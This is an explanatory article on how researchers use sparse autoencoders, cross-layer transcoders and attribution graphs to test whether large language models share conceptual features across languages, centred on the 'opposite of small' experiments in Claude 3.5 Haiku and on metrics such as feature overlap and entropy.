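# Shared conceptual features across languages in large language models, and whether they grow with scale

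## How a language model represents text inside

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, often mostly English with many other languages mixed in, and the trained model can usually answer the same question in several of them. Its answers alone do not show how it does this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research on the company's Claude models, describes two possibilities. A separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" could run in parallel, or the languages could share a common core.

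A model with a separate system for each language would have to learn the capital of Peru from English text and then learn it again from French text. A model with one shared store of concepts could learn the fact once and use it in every language. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. A model might also combine the two designs, sharing facts across languages but keeping a separate grammar for each language.

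### One sentence in three languages

The sentence "The cat drinks milk" is "Le chat boit du lait" in French and "猫喝牛奶" in Chinese. Before the model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The splits vary by tokenizer, but plausible ones are "The", "cat", "drinks", "milk"; "Le", "chat", "boit", "du", "lait"; and "猫", "喝", "牛奶". Each token has an identity number. The three versions share no numbers, so nothing in the input connects "milk" with "lait" or "牛奶".

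Other sentences would share some tokens. If the English and French versions ended with a full stop, they would probably share that token. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), a study of how writing systems affect multilingual training, predicts high token overlap only between languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish. According to earlier research reviewed in *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), real text collections in different languages overlap more than one might think, partly because people mix languages as they write. A shared token can also have different meanings in different languages, such as "chat", which means "cat" in French and "conversation" in English.

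The model replaces each token with a list of numbers from a learned table. This list is the token's first hidden state, which the model revises in a series of steps called layers. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with about four billion parameters (numbers set during training), has 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers (Qian and Scherrer, 2026, *Language Defaults Before Content*). A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the hidden state at "drinks" can include information about an earlier word such as "cat". An MLP block, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

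After the last layer the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write this step as

scores = Wᵀ · LN(h)

where h is the hidden state, LN is a rescaling and W is a table with one column for each token. A high score means a probable next token. The model adds one token to the text and runs again.

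Suppose the model is given three unfinished sentences: "The cat drinks", "Le chat boit du" and "猫喝". Good continuations are "milk", "lait" and "牛奶". The input and output tokens both differ across the three languages, so any shared concept of milk must be in the hidden states between them, as a few thousand unlabeled numbers.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block, are easy to match to a concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists "French neurons" among the examples researchers have found. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.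 Studying that neuron would give a misleading picture of how English and Korean overlap in the model. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives polysemanticity as a reason not to rely on neurons in multilingual research.

The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and showed that they can store more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rare. The network gives each feature its own direction in the space of possible hidden states. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but for many more if some overlap is tolerable. The overlap causes interference, so a strong signal along one direction also produces a weak signal along nearby ones. Each neuron is one axis of its layer's space, and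 the meaningful directions need not line up with the axes.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to more than one thing. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is active only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must otherwise guess among three tokens, for an average error of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is active in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers error, so it favours the neuron that responds to both A and B.

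### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a model's recorded hidden states. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. For each feature i it first calculates how active that feature is in the hidden state x:

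fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is the encoding. The list eᵢ contains the feature's encoder weights, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The reconstruction then adds up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty makes the description sparse, meaning that most features are zero. Some newer SAEs instead use a learned threshold or keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

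A toy example has three features and a hidden state of two numbers. The feature directions are (1, 0) for "milk", (0, 1) for "French text" and (−1, −1) for "computer code". Their encoder weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−½, −½) respectively, and all constants are zero.

| Text | Hidden state | Milk | French | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, about milk | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
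| French, about milk | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0 | (3, 2) |
| Computer code | (−4, −4) | 0 | 0 | 4 | (−4, −4) |
| Code that mentions milk | (−1, −4) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | (−2.5, −2.5) |

The autoencoder recovers the features in the first three rows exactly, even though there are more features than dimensions. In the last row, two features that rarely occur together interfere with each other, and the autoencoder misses "milk" entirely. The first two rows show a distinction central to this subject. "Milk" is a language-agnostic feature, equally active in English and French, while "French text" is a language-specific one.

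Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the team tested it on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language, this feature had a higher average activity than any other. The result is striking, but it concerns one famous landmark, and the team offers it only as a basic check.

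SAEs reconstruct hidden states imperfectly, which affects every finding that relies on them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. Quality also varies between models. On a different measure, where 1 is a perfect copy, Qian and Scherrer found values of 0.90 to 0.96 for the SAEs of Gemma 3 4B and only 0.26 to 0.55 for those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE that leaves out that much could easily miss a concept that languages share.

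Labels are another problem, because researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report weak activity on other landmarks, but reply in effect that the strongest activations fit the label well and affect the output most. Both points can be true, so a feature's weak activity on texts in two languages is poor evidence that either text contains the concept in its label.

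Researchers also disagree about how much dictionaries improve on neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues compared with neurons in earlier layers, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues in its title for the units that the model already has, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) claims in its subtitle that many features of a related tool are "neurons in disguise". If so, some of the features that languages share may turn out to be neurons, which would change how researchers look for them more than the conclusion that languages share them.

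### From contents to computation: the cross-layer transcoder

An SAE describes what a hidden state contains at one layer, but not how the model got from "chat" and "boit" to "lait". To study that, researchers use transcoders, which take an MLP block's input and predict its output, also using a few active features. These features then replace the block's computation in the analysis.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea to the whole model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it with two formulas. The features at layer ℓ read the hidden state there:

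a^ℓ = JumpReLU(E^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets everything below a threshold to zero, and E^ℓ holds the encoder weights. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of that layer and of all layers before it:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ D^(k→ℓ) a^k, for k from 1 to ℓ

Here D^(k→ℓ) holds the directions that features of layer k write into layer ℓ. A milk feature that becomes active at layer 10 can contribute directly at layers 11, 12 and beyond, so the dictionary does not need a separate copy of it for each layer. This keeps the map of a computation short enough for a person to follow.

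Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. They also replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with its largest CLT, and the resulting copy had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the copy agree exactly with the original. The corrected copy may still compute its answer differently, and the method does not explain how attention selects which positions to read from. Roughly, early layers have many features that are active on particular words, late layers have many that promote particular words in the output, and more abstract features are common in the middle layers.

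### Activity is not use

A feature may be active in English, French and Chinese without influencing what the model writes, because it might represent something about the input that later layers don't use. To test whether it has an influence, researchers change the model's internal activity during a run and observe the output.

The simplest intervention switches a feature off. Deng and colleagues do this by removing from the hidden state whatever lies along the feature's direction:

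x′ = x − d dᵀx

with d scaled to length 1. In the toy example, switching off "French text" turns (3, 2) into (3, 0), exactly the hidden state of the English sentence about milk. If the toy were a working model that used the feature, its next word should change from "lait" to "milk". If the output stayed French, the feature would not be what sets the language, or at least not alone.

Researchers can also strengthen a feature or replace it with another. When Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activity, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also had Claude name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The replacement experiment is more informative because researchers can predict the specific new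 answer. Holding a feature far above its normal range shows that it can drive the output, but is weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary use.

Arad and colleagues found that the text that activates a feature can differ from what the feature makes the model write. In Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, one feature was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it had no useful effect, and strengthening it enough made the model repeat "school". Strengthening another feature, whose direction favoured the word "hair", produced fluent sentences about hair, although the feature's activity did not match that word in the input. In a sample of features from every layer, those in the first half of the model mostly tracked the input, and those in the last third mostly affected the output. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, so their role is harder to establish.

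The mismatch also appears with languages. Qian and Scherrer took the hidden state at the end of a prompt asking for an English translation and copied it into a run that was meant to produce another language. Between 76% and 97% of outputs were then in English. When they instead changed the SAE features they had linked to the languages, only 0 to 5% were. Fifty features captured over 90% of the difference between Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, yet changing the features they had identified did not switch the language. They altered only one position in one layer at a time, so the missing influence may lie elsewhere in the model. A failed intervention on features does not prove that the model lacks the information.

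### Two claims, and four meanings of scale

The first claim from this research is that models process different languages partly with the same features. Anthropic makes this claim cautiously, saying that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, and its main example is a request for the opposite of "small". The second claim is that this sharing grows with scale. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

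"Scale" can mean four things here. Used alone, it usually refers to the number of parameters. It can also refer to the amount of training data, or to training time, as when researchers compare copies of one model saved early and late in the same run. Finally, it can refer to model generation, since a newer model may be better than its predecessor at the same size, with a different mix of languages or a different tokenizer. The size of the SAE or CLT is separate from the model's scale, since a dictionary of one million features and a dictionary of 34 million can describe the same model.

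Anthropic's announcement does not name the smaller model or give a parameter count for either, so its comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the other three. A clean test would need models that differ only in parameter count, examined with dictionaries of similar quality. One of the two claims could also be true without the other. A small model may already use shared features for most of what it represents about milk, and a larger one may gain many new shared features but even more that serve a single language. The number of shared features would then rise while their proportion fell.

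## One question in English, French and Chinese, traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's main example of shared features comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence, asking for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese, and mapped the features that led to each answer. They then swapped some of those features for others to test whether the answers would change as the maps predicted.

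### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how a model produced one output token on one prompt. Researchers draw it from the corrected copy of the model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues report that about 235 of the transcoder's features were active on an average token in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The graph has a node for each active feature at each position in the text, for each input token and for each likely output token. It also has error nodes, which represent whatever the features don't reproduce. For the Haiku transcoder, this error was about 22% by the team's measure. Error nodes can influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced their values.

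Arrows between the nodes show influence. The weight of an arrow is

(activity of the source) × (strength of its connection to the target)

To keep these connections simple, the researchers freeze attention. They record how much each position attended to every other position in the real run and treat those amounts as constants. The input to a feature is then the sum of the contributions from the arrows that point to it. Suppose a "small" feature with activity 4 connects to a "large" feature with strength ½, which contributes 2. Another feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5. The total is 3, and if that is above the "large" feature's threshold, its activity is 3.

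Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path and add up all the paths between two nodes. If A is the table of rescaled weights, the table of total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The term A covers single arrows, A² covers paths of two arrows, and so on. If "small" supplies half of the input to "large", and "large" supplies 60% of the input to the output token, then "small" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through that path. By default the researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one arrow in 500.

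The result can still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers simplify it by hand. They give each feature a rough label based on the texts on which it is active and the tokens it promotes. They then group features that play a similar role on the prompt into a "supernode". In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The prompt asked for an acronym, so only the initial D mattered, and the researchers combined the three into one supernode. They also tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough.

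The published diagrams summarize a pruned map of a copy of the model. Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses and test them with interventions on the original model. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not redraw a group to fit a result.

Some effects in such a test are almost automatic. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Weakening A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections as the graph. The effects on C and the output are more informative. Over 20 test prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another feature in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off. Agreement between the copy and the original got much worse many layers after a change.

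### Three prompts and one circuit

The English prompt is *The opposite of "small" is "*, the French prompt is *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, and the Chinese prompt is the equivalent sentence with 小. Each prompt stops before the answer, and the model continues with a word for "big" in the prompt's language, such as "grand" in French.

Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into three parts. The operand is the concept to work on, "small". The operation is what to do with it, in this case to find the antonym. The remaining part is the output language. In notation,

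answer = word(language, operation(operand))

so the answer to the French prompt is word(French, antonym(small)).

The graphs for the three languages are very similar. Features at the "small" token represent smallness, and features at the final token represent the request for an antonym. Together they activate features for largeness, which promote words for "large". Another group of features tracks the language of the text and favours the word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the team considers multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain after pruning on all three.

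If this description is right, researchers should be able to change one part without changing the other two. They should also be able to take the replacement from an English prompt and use it in French or Chinese. This transfer would fail in a model with a separate system for each language, because features for English would have no role in producing a French answer.

### Swapping the parts

| Part changed | Features removed and added | Where in the model | New answer |
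|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features out, synonym features in | Middle layers, at the final token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Smallness features out, heat features in | Early layers, at "small", "petit" or "小" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | One language's detection features out, another's in | First few layers, at the final token | The answer in the new language |

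For the first swap, Lindsey and colleagues took both the antonym and synonym features from English prompts, using *A synonym of "small" is "* for the synonym features. In each language they pushed the antonym features below zero and added the synonym features, and the model answered with a suitable synonym in that language. The features that promote "large" became less active, as expected from the graph. Features earlier in the circuit did not change, but this is not further evidence, because a change in the middle layers cannot affect earlier ones.

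Synonym and antonym features do not seem to be the same directions with opposite signs, so adding one is probably different from subtracting the other. The inner product of two directions is positive when they point in broadly the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. Every pair of synonym and antonym encoder directions had a positive inner product, and the lowest value for the directions that the features write was only slightly below zero.

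The swap changed the answer only when the synonym features reached about four times their activity on the English synonym prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times. In the state-capital experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the team used a strength of two to replace Texas with California or Georgia, but eight for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire. The team suggests that these last three fit less naturally into a circuit for US states, and by that standard the synonym features also fit rather badly.

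The synonym features worked about equally poorly in all three languages, needing roughly a fourfold push in each before the answer changed. If they had belonged mainly to English, they should have needed a stronger push in French and Chinese. The similar thresholds are better evidence that the languages share these features than the fact that such a strong push changed the answer.

To change the operand, the researchers ran the English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" and collected the features for heat. Many features responded just to the words "small" and "hot", but the researchers chose the ones with the most influence in the graph, which seemed to represent size and temperature. When they replaced the size features with the heat features at "petit", the model gave a French antonym of "hot". The same swap in the Chinese prompt produced a Chinese antonym. Neither prompt mentions temperature,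 so the model had to apply the French or Chinese request for an antonym to a concept that came from an English sentence.

The language swap used different features. Some were active on an opening quotation mark in text in a particular language, and others at the beginning of a document in that language. Replacing one language's features with another's changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Qian and Scherrer had much less success with language features in other models, perhaps partly because they changed only one layer at a time. The prompt may matter too, since it is probably easier to switch the language of a one-word answer than that of a translation.

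Together, the swaps are strong evidence against the idea that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question with three separate systems, because features found in English change the French and Chinese answers in the expected way. Anthropic goes further and describes the result as evidence for a "shared abstract space where meanings exist" and where thinking can happen before translation into a language. The experiments directly support the claim that the languages share features, but one pair of adjectives is not enough to establish the much broader claim that these features form a general space for thought.

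### The French prompt, step by step

The simplified diagram leaves out several steps, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the French circuit in more detail. The circuit begins with "contraire", which the tokenizer splits into more than one token, perhaps "contr" and "aire", and neither piece means "opposite" on its own.

The model has to join a word's pieces before it can use the word, a step researchers call detokenization. Attention can carry information about the first piece forward to the last, where an MLP block can respond to the combination. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar with a name in their 18-layer research model. A feature in layer 1 was active on the token pair "Michael Jordan", and later features connected the name with basketball. In the French circuit, the pieces of "contraire" activate abstract features that also work in other languages. After that, the word's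 original language and the way the tokenizer split it no longer matter much.

At "petit", early features represent smallness. The rest of the computation happens mainly at the final token, the opening quotation mark, where antonym features become active in the middle layers. A weaker group of features, which the team labels "predict size", also contributes, presumably because the answer is likely to be a word about size. The simplified diagrams omit this group.

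Features that track French are also active at the quotation mark, although the full graph suggests that other words in the sentence help indicate the language. The features for largeness then combine with those for French, and the model writes "grand". In languages other than English, this last step relies more on features that promote specific words in that language, which is one of several signs that English is the model's default output language.

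The graph shows an arrow between the concepts "small" and "large" and shows that the antonym features are active, but it does not show how those features turn one concept into the other. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these features seem to do it by changing the model's attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed. The team calls this a kind of counterexample to its own approach.

### The missing attention step

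An attention layer contains many units called heads. Each head determines which positions to read from and transforms what it reads before passing it on. A head that read "small" and wrote "large" would explain the arrow in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that such "opposite heads" existed but could not confirm it at the time. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a forum post, gave the idea some independent support. It reports heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south" in models of various sizes and designs.

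A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method that can explain where a head looks. A head gives each position a score, and positions with higher scores receive more attention. Leaving out some details, the score is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the hidden state at the position that is reading, x_k is the hidden state at the position it might read, and W is a table of numbers that belongs to the head. The team used SAEs to write both hidden states as sums of features. If x_q contains features i with activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and x_k contains features j, the score becomes

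score = Σᵢⱼ fᵢ fⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + error and constant terms

Each pair of features has its own term, so researchers can see which pairs made the head attend to a position. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph.

On the French prompt, a limited set of attention heads carried the influence of "small" on "large". Where these heads attended depended on "opposite" features at the attending position and "adjective" features at the position attended to. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "opposite" features, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict "peu" (little), "faible" (weak) and "petit" itself. Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

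This fills in much of the missing step. The researchers only took something away, and the model stopped giving the opposite. That is better evidence about how the model normally answers the question than adding synonym features at six times their usual strength, which is implausibly high.

It also makes the synonym swap look less impressive. In that swap, Lindsey and colleagues removed the antonym features and added synonym features, and the model produced a synonym. Kamath and colleagues got synonyms just by weakening "opposite" features. The two experiments used different features and interventions, so they are not directly comparable, but some of the original swap's effect may have come from removing the antonym features. The operand swap does not have this problem, because removing "small" from the sentence would not be enough to make the model answer with an antonym of "hot".

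The new method explains the score at each position, but a head's attention depends on how the scores compare. A head may read one word mainly because something lowered the score of another, which the method can miss. Kamath and colleagues also report this experiment only for French. The feature swaps are compatible with the English and Chinese prompts using the same heads, but also with the shared antonym features directing different heads in each language.

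### What the swaps leave open

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents successes. They describe the examples as existence proofs, which is fair because one good example is enough to show that a model can share a mechanism between languages. The examples don't establish how often the model does so, especially since the method is most likely to succeed on prompts with a simple structure.

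"Small" and "big" are also among the first words language learners meet. The training data must contain them many times in all three languages, often in similar sentences. A model could share a circuit across languages for such common pairs but have much weaker connections between, say, French and Chinese legal terms. The team says it saw the same pattern in other prompts, with the central step relying on language-agnostic features, but those prompts were simple too.

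Another difficulty is that each swap changed a whole hand-made group at once, so it tested only the group's combined effect. A group may mix features that work in every language with features that contribute only in English. Groups are hard to avoid, because a transcoder can split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features.

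Splitting can also make the graphs understate sharing. If a transcoder has learned one "small" feature for French and another for Chinese, the graphs will show two features even where the model uses one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound. This is reasonable for mechanisms that the transcoder has split up, but the labels can overstate sharing. Someone who labels two features "size" after reading a few example texts may overlook a difference that affects the model's computation.

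The large values that the interventions often need are another reason for caution. Ameisen and colleagues think they are needed because the interventions capture a mechanism only in part. The rest may lie in related features outside the group or in model activity that the transcoder misses. Some of it also likely lies in attention. In the methods paper, the researchers held attention patterns fixed both in the graphs and during interventions, so a swap could not have any effect that depends on redirecting attention. They also usually tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

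The swaps ran in only one direction. The replacement features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts, and they worked in French and Chinese. This could happen if the three languages shared concepts on equal terms, or if the model converted French and Chinese into something close to English and worked out the answer in that form. A useful check would be to add synonym features from a Chinese prompt to the English and French prompts. If the features needed about the same strength in all three languages, the case for sharing on equal terms would be stronger.

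## How sharing between languages is measured

The feature swaps on "small" and "large" show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can share a mechanism between languages, but each swap takes careful work on a single prompt. To estimate how common sharing is, researchers need a score they can calculate automatically over many texts. Most of these scores use parallel text, which is the same content in two or more languages. Some compare the features that are active in each version, while others compare whole hidden states. Researchers call similarity between hidden states representational alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

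### Feature overlap

Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the paragraph. If A and B are the sets of features for two versions, then

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. This is also known as intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. The team calculated it separately for each layer and each pair of languages.

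Suppose an English paragraph activates 240 features at some layer, its French translation activates 200, and 110 features are active in both. The number active in at least one is 240 + 200 − 110 = 330, so the overlap is 110/330, or 0.33.

On its own, 0.33 is hard to interpret because some features are active in almost any paragraph. They might respond to commas, the ends of sentences or formal prose. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated pair shares 50 features, the overlap is 50/390, or 0.13. The difference of about 0.2 between 0.33 and this unrelated-text baseline depends on the two texts having the same content.

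The gap matters more than the raw score because the baseline can vary between layers, language pairs and models. Another layer might have a higher overlap of 0.45 but a baseline of 0.40, so translations there overlap barely more than random paragraphs do. The baseline also has to use the same pair of languages. English and French share an alphabet and most punctuation marks whatever the topic, so their baseline is probably higher than the one for English and Chinese.

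Even with a baseline, it is not always clear which of two models shares more. In the example, the overlap is 2.6 times the baseline. A second model with an overlap of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.30 would have a larger gap but a smaller ratio, so the ranking would depend on which of the two is used.

The highest possible overlap also depends on how many features each text activates. If the English text activates 240 features and the French text 200, the maximum is 200/240, or 0.83. If the French text activated only 120, the maximum would be 0.5, even if all of them were also active in English. Two English paraphrases of the same paragraph would not reach 1 either. Their overlap would be a useful upper reference point, since there is little reason to expect a translation to overlap with the original more than a paraphrase does.

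The sets also leave out the order in which features were active and how strongly each was active. "The dog bit the man" and "L'homme a mordu le chien" ("The man bit the dog") probably activate many of the same features, although they describe opposite events. Unrelated paragraphs are an easy comparison because they differ in topic as well as in what they claim. A large gap is good evidence that two languages share features for topics and word meanings, but weaker evidence that they share a representation of exactly what the text says. Comparing paragraphs on the same topic that make different claims would be a harder test.

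### Why overlap rises with text length

Text length also affects the score. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) revisited these measurements that September in *Circuits Updates* and found that the overlap between translations increased with sample length. *Circuits Updates* is a series of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which asks readers to treat them like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

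Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations for the increase. First, it could be an artefact of the method. A feature counts as active if it activates even once, so a long text gives it more chances to activate by accident, perhaps weakly and because of flaws in the dictionary. Features unrelated to meaning, such as ones that track position in the text, could also add to the overlap. Second, the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it reads, and that representation might be more similar across languages.

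To separate the two, they took matching English and French paragraphs and measured the overlap between the two first sentences, then between the two last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so accidental activity should affect them equally. But by the time the model reaches the last sentence, it has the rest of the paragraph as context. The last sentences generally had the higher overlap, as expected if context makes the representations more alike.

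They then repeated the comparison with unrelated paragraphs and found that the last sentences overlapped less than the first sentences. If accidental activity were responsible, the overlap should have been about the same. The result also fits the context explanation, since more context should make translations more alike and unrelated texts less alike. "She had never liked the place" could open many different stories, but by the end of a paragraph the hidden states can contain details about which place it was and what happened there.

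Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model has a richer understanding later in the text. Features that mark the start of a document could also explain the result for unrelated sentences, because they would be active in any two first sentences and raise their overlap. But these features would also raise the overlap between matching first sentences, which was still lower than the overlap between matching last sentences, so they don't explain the main result.

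The test does not show that context explains the whole effect of length, because it compares sentences of similar length. Accidental activity may still accumulate over a long paragraph. Researchers who compare overlap scores from different studies should check that the texts were about equally long. They should also check this when comparing two languages, since the tokenizer may split one into many more tokens than the other.

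### The entropy of a feature over languages

Overlap describes a pair of texts. Researchers can also score each feature by how evenly its activity is spread over languages, which doesn't require translations. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, did this for small models that they trained on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They took 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, balanced across the five languages, and counted the sequences in each language in which a feature was active on at least one token. If A_l is the count for language l, the feature's share for that language is

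p_l = A_l / (sum of A over all five languages)

and its score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its highest possible value:

H = −Σ p_l ln p_l / ln 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. For a feature with shares of 40%, 30%, 30%, 0% and 0%, the first term is −0.4 · ln 0.4, or 0.367, the next two are 0.361 each, and the last two are 0. The total is 1.089, and dividing it by ln 5, or 1.609, gives a score of 0.68.

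| English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0.68 |
| 67% | 8.25% | 8.25% | 8.25% | 8.25% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

The two features that score 0.68 are quite different. One works about equally well in three European languages and not at all in the other two. The other is mainly an English feature that is sometimes active elsewhere. The score alone doesn't show which languages share a feature, so readers have to look at the individual shares.

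A high score also doesn't mean that the feature represents a concept. A feature that is active at the end of every sentence would be active at similar rates in all five languages and score close to 1, although it carries no information about what the sentence describes. A polysemantic feature could do the same by responding to recipes in French and computer code in Chinese. The score depends only on the languages of the sequences in which a feature is active, and those sequences don't have to be translations of each other. Feature overlap is less affected by this problem, because an end-of-sentence feature also raises the overlap for unrelated texts and so largely cancels out in the gap.

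Harrasse and colleagues also calculated a second version from the 100 sequences on which each feature was most active. The two versions can differ. A feature that is active equally often in every language but more strongly in English scores 1 on the large sample, while its top 100 sequences may be nearly all English. The top-100 version is closer to how researchers label features, and the large sample includes weak activity that may mean little. In this study, the overall pattern across layers was similar for both.

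To score a whole layer, the team weighted each feature's score by how often the feature is active, then averaged. This gives common features much more influence. Suppose a layer has one feature that scores 1 and is active on 10% of tokens, and another that scores 0 and is active on 1%. The simple average is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.91. If the common feature is the one for the ends of sentences, the layer looks highly multilingual for a rather uninteresting reason. The weighting can also lower a layer's score if a few language-specific features are active on most tokens.

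### Choices that change feature scores

Both feature scores depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as active. Suppose researchers raise the threshold in the earlier example, so that weak activity no longer counts. The English text might then have 150 active features and the French text 130, with 90 in common. The overlap rises from 0.33 to 90/190, or 0.47. If the unrelated pair now has 20 features in common, its overlap falls to 20/260, or 0.08. The higher threshold has doubled the gap between the two pairs without any change to the model.

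A higher threshold can also reduce the overlap. A feature might have an activity of 5 on the English text and 1 on the French one, perhaps because the model has seen less French. With a threshold of 2, this shared feature would be counted as specific to English. A language with generally weaker activity would therefore seem to share fewer features because of the threshold. One remedy is to report the scores at several thresholds. Another is to use the activity levels themselves, adding up the smaller of the two values for each feature and dividing by the sum of the larger values. For the toy sentences about milk, with activities of (3, 0) in English and (3, 2) in French, this gives 3/5, or 0.6, while counting active features gives 0.5.

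Dictionary size can also change the scores in either direction. A larger dictionary may split a single "milk" feature into separate features for each language, which lowers the overlap for this concept from 1 to 0. Attribution graphs have the same problem. If the larger dictionary instead splits milk by subject, into drinking, cooking and farming, the features may all remain active in both languages. A small dictionary can make unrelated texts look similar. If it has only a broad "food" feature, that feature would be active for both a bread recipe and an article about cheese.

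Comparing models is difficult because two dictionaries of equal size may not describe them in equal detail, since the larger model may have more to describe. Gaps in the reconstruction can hide shared concepts or inflate the score. For example, if the missing part were mostly specific to Chinese, the measured overlap between English and Chinese would be too high.

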